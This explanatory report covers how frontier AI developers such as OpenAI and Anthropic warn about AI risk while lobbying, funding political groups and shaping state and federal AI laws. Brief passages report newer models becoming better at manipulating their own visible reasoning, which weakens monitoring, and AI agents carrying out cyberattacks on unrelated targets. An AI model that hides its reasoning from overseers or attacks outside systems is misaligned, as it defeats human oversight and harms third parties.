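# Political engagement by AI developers who warn about AI risks

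## Who are the AI developers that warn about AI, and why do they engage in politics?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Several of these companies warn that their technology could cause a catastrophe. They also lobby governments, propose legislation and give money to political groups, mostly in the United States.

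The best-known warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released on 30 May 2023. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude; and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind Gemini. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured scientists in the field, also signed. The statement proposes no policy and does not commit its signatories to doing anything differently.

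### What the companies warn of now

By 2026 the warnings had become longer and more specific. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their successors. He is worried partly because OpenAI's main way of telling whether a model is behaving well, which is to read the reasoning it writes out as it works, is getting weaker. The company tries not to train that reasoning directly, so that the model gains nothing by hiding things there. But Pachocki reports that newer models mix their reasoning with conversations and tool use that the company has to supervise, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything out. He concludes that no laboratory has solved these problems well enough to keep "scaling at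 maximum speed for much longer".

Six days after that essay, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It warns of loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption, and calls on the industry to slow down. According to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*, he made the call because AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI and because a group of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on unrelated targets in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Anthropic also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus for selling shares to the public. Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) counted roughly 80 pages of risk factors in the prospectus, compared with 48 pages describing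 the business.

Google DeepMind's tone is more optimistic. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay on his personal page, Hassabis expects AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain within a few years and hopes for an era of abundance. But he also writes that progress is "outpacing our understanding of the technology", and that people will need robust safeguards to keep control of systems that improve themselves. The parent company's language is milder. In an update on responsible AI, Google (2026) promises to "vigorously collaborate to set standards" with governments, academics and civil society. It is unclear which of the two texts represents Google's view of the danger.

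Elon Musk also belongs on the list. He runs SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Musk replied that Amodei was right and reposted his own message from 2023, adding that he had "been sounding the alarm on AI for a long time", Financial Express reported.

Others in the industry, such as Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, have mostly played down such dangers. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing the one-sentence statement of 2023, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed it but none from Meta had. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* recounts that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly rebuked Amodei in 2025 after Amodei called for limits on chip exports to China. Executives of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI helped to launch a political fund that favours lighter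 regulation. The involvement of OpenAI executives suggests that the same company can include both people who warn about AI and people who resist rules.

### The reasons they give

All three laboratories whose heads signed the 2023 sentence cite competition. They argue that safety work takes time, staff and computing power, so a developer that stops to do it while its rivals carry on will fall behind. Its pause may not make anybody much safer either, because the danger depends on what every frontier developer does. Each company therefore has a reason to keep going, even if all of them would rather slow down together, and a rule that binds everyone removes that reason.

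Amodei concluded in a January 2026 essay, excerpted by Lockwood, that "the only solution is legislation". In a conversation published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

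Anthropic is the clearest case. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself, originally committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the company mainly justified the change by citing a collective action problem, in which the risk depends on all frontier developers and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed alone. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) described the change as a softening of the policy's central commitment.

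Shortly before, Anthropic had praised a Californian transparency law, saying it would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments "as competition intensifies". This sequence fits the argument fairly well, but the account comes from a company explaining why it changed its own promise, and some evidence points against it. Lehane writes that OpenAI has slowed or stopped work on unsafe systems before and will do so again. One company can evidently hold back for a while, but it is harder to say for how long and what it would lose by doing so.

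Another reason is that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about a complicated technology, and its effects tend to become clear only when it is too late to manage them easily. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses both points to explain why Anthropic at first asked for little regulation. He argues that detailed safety laws in 2023 and 2024 would probably have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. The company therefore settled on transparency, meaning that developers should publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Governments could write rules for specific risks once those risks were clear. He thinks they are now clear enough, and wants mandatory testing by outsiders and a government power to block dangerous models.

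He changed his mind largely because of a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic built the model and controlled who could use it, so the company was well placed to see the problem early and was an obvious source for officials who wanted to understand it.

Hassabis's plan also relies on the companies at first, but tries to reduce that reliance over time. He proposes an American standards body, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. At first it would develop its tests in consultation with the laboratories. Later it should have the expertise to write its own tests and keep them secret from the companies, so that nobody can tune a model to pass. The companies' knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but a much weaker reason to let them choose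 the policy. A government that learns about a danger mainly from the firms that create it will have trouble noticing what those firms leave out.

Amodei and Lehane add that there is little time to legislate. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and Amodei writes that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in a data centre. Lehane says time is running out to put safeguards in place, and he would rather have an imperfect law soon than wait for a perfect one.

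### The race to the top

These reasons explain why a worried company would talk to governments, but not why it would build the technology in the first place. Anthropic's answer is what it calls a "race to the top". Amodei argues that staying out would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, while building too fast would be reckless. The company therefore tries to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, so that others start to compete on safety too.

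The commentator Dubach sets out the reasoning in *Two Anthropics*. If careful laboratories fall behind, careless ones set the frontier. A careful laboratory at the frontier can hire the best safety researchers, publish its practices and speak to governments with credibility. Rivals see the practices working and copy them. Politics is therefore part of the plan from the start, because market position gets the company listened to. Big Technology reported in 2025 that Amodei hoped Anthropic's growing size would help him influence the direction of the industry. OpenAI has reasoned similarly. Pachocki recalls that the company sought far more computing power from about 2017 because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and "influence the impacts of AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

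Rivals sometimes copy a developer's safety commitments. When Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems, Altman said within a day or so that OpenAI would do the same. The February change to Anthropic's safety policy is evidence against such copying, since the company complained that its rivals had not bound themselves.

A deeper problem with the argument is that it implies a sincere company and an ambitious one should both build the best model they can, grow quickly and get close to governments. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a company's commercial success which kind it is.

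### The conflict built into the role

The firms that know most about the danger also profit from the technology, and the rules they ask for would bind them. This conflict appears in Anthropic's prospectus, where the company asks investors for money to build more powerful models and warns that such models could be catastrophic. The company also treats regulation as a threat to its business. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a passage in which it fears "sweeping regulatory responses" after a serious accident anywhere in the industry. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* points out that the value of such companies depends on the continued spread of a technology that even its makers say could do worldwide harm.

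Warning that a product might end the world also makes it sound powerful, which gives people a reason to suspect the developers' motives. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the one-sentence 2023 warning was a marketing ploy on the day the signatories published it.

### Some terms

Lobbying is contacting officials to influence law or policy, and preparing for that contact. If an OpenAI employee meets a senator's staff to argue for mandatory safety tests, both the meeting and the hours spent preparing for it are lobbying. An essay addressed to the general public is not lobbying, though it may serve the same purpose.

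Much of this lobbying concerns preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. California and New York, for instance, require frontier developers to publish a safety framework. A preemptive federal law could cancel those requirements without replacing them with anything as strict. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) opposes preemption unless the federal rules are at least as strong as those it proposes there.

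Most of the political money described here passes through two kinds of organisation. One is the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors and may not coordinate its spending with candidates. Executives of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. It planned to spend $125 million in 2026 on behalf of candidates who support lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

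Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, is a 501(c)(4) organisation, a type of US advocacy nonprofit that may do some election work and generally need not name its donors publicly. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to the group, explaining that "vast resources" had gone to the other side and that the company did not want to stay uninvolved. It gave another $20 million in July, and disclosed both gifts voluntarily.

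Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. For example, large developers would be guilty of it if they persuaded a legislature to require a licence that newcomers couldn't afford and that did little for safety. Anthropic's critics accuse it of wanting something similar. Amodei replied, in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), that the company tries hard to propose rules that put frontier developers at a disadvantage, and that whether regulation serves the public or the incumbents "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He is surely right on the last point, so settling the charge requires reading the bills.

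The last two terms describe motives. Sincere advocacy is asking for a policy because one believes it reduces the danger one describes. Influence-seeking is asking for a policy because it improves one's own market or political position. A chief executive who backs a testing law is engaged in sincere advocacy if she does so because she expects it to catch a dangerous model, and in influence-seeking if she does so because she expects it to put a competitor out of business.

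A political position can be both sincere and self-interested. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips and says they will keep powerful AI out of the hands of authoritarian governments. The controls would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposes the controls and may sincerely think they are a mistake. Belief and interest can coincide without anyone at either company lying, and over time the interest may well shape the belief. A company and its executives can also take different political positions. OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules, while some of its executives helped launch Leading the Future.

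Even if we could establish whether a developer's motives were selfish or sincere, we would still not know whether the rules it supports make people safer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow, and argues that genuine concern does not entitle an industry to police itself.

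## How do these companies reach legislators and regulators?

The developers that warn about AI began lobbying the federal government only recently. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023, and Axios (2023) put its spending in the third quarter of that year at $50,000 or more. Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen opposes AI regulation, also registered for the first time and spent $120,000 in the same quarter. OpenAI spent $380,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). By the summer of 2026, it was spending more than $380,000 a month on average.

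### Lobbyists and former officials

A company can employ its own lobbyists, hire an outside firm, or both. Anthropic registered in its own name in the federal database in March 2024, so an outside firm probably did its lobbying in 2023. By the first quarter of 2026 it had seven lobbyists on staff. It has also hired the lobbying firm Aquia Group, and congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC* shows $240,000 over four filings up to January 2026. OpenAI's outside lobbyists have included Tony Samp, who heads AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper.

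These teams are small by Washington standards. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 88 and Meta had 86. Issue One (2026), a nonprofit that works on money in politics, counted 324 for the same six companies in the second quarter.

Many lobbyists used to work for the institutions they now lobby, so they know how offices there make decisions and whom to call. In its lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed three new lobbyists, all former federal staff. Benjamin Merkel had been legislative director to Senator Patty Murray and then a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025. Anthony Cimino had worked for the House Financial Services Committee until 2012. Justin Maturo had worked at the Department of Defense and then as deputy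 chief of staff to a member of the House until January 2026.

Anthropic has also recruited policy staff from government, including Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, both formerly of the Biden administration. A third Biden official, Ben Buchanan, advised the company (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). Buchanan was one of the main designers of the "AI diffusion rule", which restricted exports of advanced chips. That experience is useful to Anthropic, whose lobbying reports for the first half of 2026 still list the rule among their subjects.

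Such hires can also backfire when the government changes. Albergotti reported that Trump administration officials complained about them at a White House meeting and had come to see Anthropic as an obstacle. The company did employ some people who had worked for Republicans, including the lobbyist Mary Croghan.

### How much they spend

The table shows federal lobbying spending in the third quarter of three years, in millions of dollars. The earlier figures come mostly from Axios' 2023 reports and its *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The 2026 figures come from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), Infobae, and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Verge.

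| Company | Q3 2023 | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Google | 3.0 | 3.6 | usually over 3 |
| Microsoft | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2 or more |
| Anthropic | 0.05 or more | just over 1 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | under 0.4 | under 1 | 1.53 |

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to a Financial Times calculation relayed by PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). That total matches the sum of the $1,560,000 in Anthropic's first-quarter filing and the $1.97 million that Quartz (2026) reported for the second quarter. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in all of 2025. OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the first half of 2026.

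Both companies set new records for lobbying spending in the third quarter, as did Nvidia, which spent slightly more than either at $2.15 million. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of a watchdog group, puts the total for the three at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's. That would make exact comparisons impossible, but it doesn't obviously explain an extra $1.7 million, so the lower total seems safer.

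Even so, Meta alone spent slightly more than the three of them together. Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of 2026 and Microsoft about $5 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. These companies also lobby about privacy, content moderation, digital taxes and other issues, so it is unclear how much of the money concerns AI, or how much of Google's spending serves DeepMind. Anthropic's two gifts to Public First Action came to about seven times what it spent on federal lobbying from January to September.

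### What they lobby about

In the third quarter of 2026 the developers' lobbyists worked on a mixture of safety and ordinary business. Anthropic listed the following subjects, among others:

- AI provisions in the Kids Online Safety Act
- export controls in the AI OVERWATCH Act
- Trump's executive order renaming AI "superintelligence"
- the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make the developers of data centres bear their electricity costs

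OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, oversight of AI safety, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. It contacted Congress, the White House, the Small Business Administration, and the Departments of Commerce and State.

Anthropic has lobbied on a broad range of issues. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that its second-quarter lobbying focused on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues. The company's own *Lobbying Report* (2026) for that quarter also names bills on military AI, children's safety and the effect of AI on jobs, as well as health care, energy and "distillation", the training of one model on the outputs of another. Military procurement and "acceptable use", meaning the limits a developer sets on what customers may do with its models, appear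 in both the first-quarter and second-quarter filings. Anthropic's lobbyists contacted Congress and the White House in the first quarter and added the Commerce and Treasury Departments in the second.

OpenAI has sometimes given much less detail. Its *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 listed its lobbying issues as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright".

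A list of the subjects a company lobbied on does not show which side it took. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls in the third quarter of 2026, and they want opposite things. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that finding out whether a company supports a provision requires looking at its public positions and documents. People often skip this step. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", since POGO itself notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

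The effect of the spending is even harder to judge. In 2025 Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against a provision that would have preempted state AI laws. Albergotti thought then that the lobbying probably wouldn't make much difference. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, so Anthropic got what it wanted, but it is hard to credit any one company with such a lopsided vote. Higher spending can also be a sign of trouble. Anthropic spent more in the second quarter of 2026 than in any previous quarter, and in that same quarter the government halted the launch of the company's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns.

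### Hearings, meetings and written proposals

Testifying before Congress is among the most valuable ways to reach legislators, and it costs very little. A chief executive who testifies gets the attention of legislators and the press for a morning, and leaves a public record that anyone can compare with later statements. Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. On 8 May 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

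Private meetings are harder to follow than published proposals. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI law on 2 June 2026, and Altman met congressional leaders the same week, but the public has no transcript of those meetings. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the White House had issued an executive order on advanced AI the day before the blueprint came out, and that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a draft bipartisan AI bill. OpenAI therefore made its case while legislators were deciding what to write.

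Access does not depend much on a lobbying budget. X, Musk's social network, spent $160,000 on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, a small fraction of what Meta or Google spent. Three years later, Musk sat to Trump's left and Huang to his right at a White House lunch for technology executives, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

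Companies also make written requests when agencies invite public comments, which agencies often do before settling on a rule or plan. The White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, and OpenAI responded that March with a proposal that Exame describes as regulatory relief in exchange for collaboration with the government.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, argues that the federal government has capabilities no private firm can replicate, including access to classified intelligence and expertise in defence against biological and nuclear weapons. It adds that many building blocks of a safety framework already exist, including developers' own voluntary commitments. Anthropic went further in October 2026 and drafted an entire AI safety bill for Congress. A busy legislative office can adopt finished text much more easily than it can turn a general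 principle into law. The company that supplies the text also chooses the definitions and thresholds from which everyone else starts.

### Acting as a group

In the summer of 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum. Axios described it as a group created specifically to engage with governments on AI policy, but added, citing Reuters, that it did not plan to lobby. These descriptions are hard to reconcile unless lobbying is defined narrowly, as asking for a particular law. The Forum could perhaps give officials technical advice without doing that. In practice, advice and lobbying are hard to separate, because a safety standard that the largest developers recommend together is an obvious candidate for a legal requirement.

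In 2026, AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in AI development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly might well break it. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies were trying to protect themselves from competition.

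The request follows naturally from the developers' claim that none of them can safely slow down alone. Granting it would also let the market leaders agree on how hard to compete, so the administration had some reason to be suspicious. OpenAI's third-quarter filing lists a more modest item, protection for sharing information. That would be easier to justify on safety grounds, because companies could warn one another about a dangerous flaw without agreeing on the pace of development.

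### The White House accord of September 2026

A company can also negotiate a voluntary pledge with the government. Several developers made safety commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, and on 29 September 2026 Trump signed a new accord with the leaders of six companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists them as Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Huang for Nvidia.

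Each company promised to take four steps, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. It will monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. It will also ensure that they do not break into computer systems in unintended ways.
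2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors will receive the reports and oversee the whole arrangement.

The companies also agreed to meet to establish common standards.

The voluntary accord on AI standards between Trump and AI leaders is not legally enforceable, according to *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Musk compared this to "grading each other's homework",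 which he considered better than each company grading only its own. Amodei was more reserved, saying after the meeting that the technology had very real risks and that the mechanism for addressing them was still under discussion.

The accord has some value because Zuckerberg and Huang, who have played down the danger of runaway AI, accepted the same outside audits as Anthropic and OpenAI. A board committee that receives an auditor's warning will also find it harder to claim ignorance later. But the accord does little about the competitive pressure that the developers say makes it hard for them to slow down. It sets no legal penalty for a company that skimps on its audit to release a model sooner.

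A pledge can also influence later laws or help prevent them. Earlier on the day of the signing, Trump had promised that the government would not limit the development of AI, and a voluntary accord let him respond to public worry without breaking that promise. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the four steps into laws or regulations over time. If Congress does so, it will begin with terms the companies have already accepted.

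## Which AI laws have they supported, opposed or tried to change?

The best evidence of a company's position on a bill is the letters and statements it issued while legislators could still change the text. Since 2023, OpenAI has moved from opposing particular state laws to endorsing several, Anthropic has asked for steadily more regulation, and Google has mostly avoided taking a position.

### Licensing in Washington and lobbying in Brussels

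In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license models above some threshold of capability and could take those licences away. The agency would also set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and outside auditors would check compliance. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework with a licensing body that September, but Congress never turned it into law.

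The European Union's AI Act puts heavy duties on systems it classes as "high-risk", such as those that screen job applicants. While the Act was still a bill, some negotiators wanted to put general-purpose models in that class because people could use them for risky purposes. Time magazine obtained documents showing that OpenAI argued against this in 2022, telling European officials that GPT-3, its main language model, was not a high-risk system in itself. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied against the classification. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 did not class such models as high-risk. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI’s New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* cites this lobbying as an example of OpenAI resisting the kind of oversight it recommends elsewhere.

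The final Act sets specific duties for providers of general-purpose models. The strictest apply to providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps).

Altman's two positions are compatible. He wanted licences for models more capable than those then on sale, while the European proposal would have covered a product OpenAI was already selling. But a sceptic would have predicted the same behaviour, since the company supported a strict rule that nobody had drafted and resisted one that was close to becoming law.

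### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the models down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year.

Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July 2024 that it would support the bill only if he amended it. It asked him to drop a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and to stop the state from penalising companies for poor precautions before any catastrophe happened. Companies would instead be liable when a catastrophe occurred, and the quality of their safety plans would count for or against them in court. Anthropic thought the science of AI safety was too young for officials to prescribe methods.

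Wiener accepted much of this in August. He removed the agency from the bill and stopped the attorney general from suing over careless practices before they caused harm, although the attorney general could still ask a court to halt a dangerous activity. Anthropic then gave the bill qualified support, telling Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain.

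OpenAI opposed even the amended bill, arguing in a letter that the federal government should regulate frontier safety and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. Google and Meta opposed it too. Musk supported it, though he said the decision was tough. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, with too little regard for how people used them.

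Anthropic weakened a specific safety bill, at least by limiting what the state could do before a disaster. It may have had good reasons. A new agency with little expertise can do harm, and a milder bill is more likely to become law, though this one still failed.

### The attempt to bar state laws

The next dispute was about whether states could regulate AI at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill set no federal safety standard to replace those laws.

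OpenAI had helped make the case for overriding state rules. In its March 2025 proposals for the AI Action Plan, it requested regulatory relief, including relief from state rules. It also urged the government to deploy frontier AI "at the pace of the private sector", which would have made the government a bigger customer. Google asked that spring for a federal override of state rules on frontier models. Neither request was as broad as the ten-year bar, but both companies wanted state rules overridden before Congress had agreed on federal ones.

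Anthropic opposed the bar publicly and in its lobbying. Amodei argued in the New York Times that it was too blunt, and proposed a federal transparency standard. The Senate removed the provision, but the idea returned in an executive order of December 2025. The order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

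### The European code of practice

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models and commits their developers to assess severe risks, keep them within stated limits and report serious incidents.

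OpenAI and Anthropic said that month that they would sign. Google signed too, but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts of the code harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign.

The companies' responses to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are some of the better evidence that their warnings affect what they accept. xAI rejected the chapters on copyright and transparency but agreed to the one on catastrophic risk. Signing was a limited concession, though, because the AI Act would bind these companies whether or not they signed.

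### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, a lighter bill based on disclosure. Large frontier developers must follow the safety framework they publish, issue a report with each new frontier model, notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final vote.

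Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, days before the legislature passed it. OpenAI had written to Governor Newsom in August without endorsing the bill. It suggested that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European code or agreed to safety testing with a federal agency. This would have spared companies duplicate work, but it would have let a voluntary agreement replace a legal duty. The final law includes a narrower version that lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as its own.

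OpenAI's conduct during the debate is disputed. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill, accuses the company of using its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. OpenAI had implied that Musk was secretly funding Encode. Calvin's account is weaker evidence than the letter, because he took part in the dispute over the bill and anyone can read the letter.

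New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, changed more before it became law. Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote it, and the version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that the bill was too broad and could burden smaller companies.

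Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill in December after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amendments dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers still have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, much faster than California requires. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the amended version. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had helped to pass the New York law as well as SB 53. That is a fair description of the final stage, but Anthropic had not backed the stricter version.

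### Illinois adds outside audits

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for Illinois's SB 315, which applies to frontier developers with revenues above $500 million. According to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), the bill resembles the California and New York laws but adds a third-party audit. California had earlier dropped that requirement. The Illinois Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026.

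According to SoylentNews' *Here's why Anthropic and OpenAI are on board with Illinois safety testing*, the Illinois law also requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone may be in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Violations can bring civil penalties, but private citizens cannot sue under the law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, was among the bill's opponents. Its head, Adam Kovacevich, said the bill would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors" in a regime without proper standards. He had a point, since few organisations had ever audited a frontier model. Google's two main rivals testified in favour of the bill. Google belonged to a group that fought it, though not everything the group says can be attributed to Google.

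The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, objected that audits would be expensive for companies with few or no lawyers. SB 315 would not require audits of firms with less than $500 million in revenue, so this is a better argument against extending the law later than against the bill itself. The bill was fairly easy for large developers to accept. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local government, told NBC News that the requirements matched what leading companies already did voluntarily. The law still makes those practices compulsory.

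### Massachusetts and the four-month evaluation

Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on a stronger proposal. On 23 July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill that included new rules for AI (Massachusetts Senate, *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI*, 2026).

*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) compares the Massachusetts proposal with the Illinois law. In Illinois, an auditor checks once a year whether a developer is following its own safety plan and making the disclosures the law requires. Massachusetts would require a similar annual review, but would also have outside evaluators examine the models themselves at least every 120 days. Regardless of the developer's own guidelines, the evaluators would judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe that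 kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or does $1 billion in property damage. The state would publish the findings but could not use them to halt development.

A company can follow a bad safety plan perfectly. The annual audit would probably not catch this, whereas the four-monthly evaluation might.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI wanted the state to follow Illinois, and warned that frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the attacks legislators feared. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The delay could do real harm if evaluators had to finish before each release. But the rule sets an interval between reviews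 and gives the state no power to stop a model, so OpenAI's objection depends heavily on how the evaluations would work in practice. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google also disagreed with Anthropic about the bill.

In a September essay, Lehane listed "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation among the things OpenAI had supported. That phrase could mean the annual compliance review, so it does not show that the company had accepted the 120-day evaluations. Lehane also wrote that OpenAI would prefer the federal government to require technical assessments.

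The proposal may well fail for reasons that have little to do with either company. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the House version of the bill has no AI provisions. Negotiators from the two chambers had been trying to combine the versions since 30 July and had not finished by early December. If they do not finish by 5 January 2027, when the session ends, the bill will fail.

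### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks

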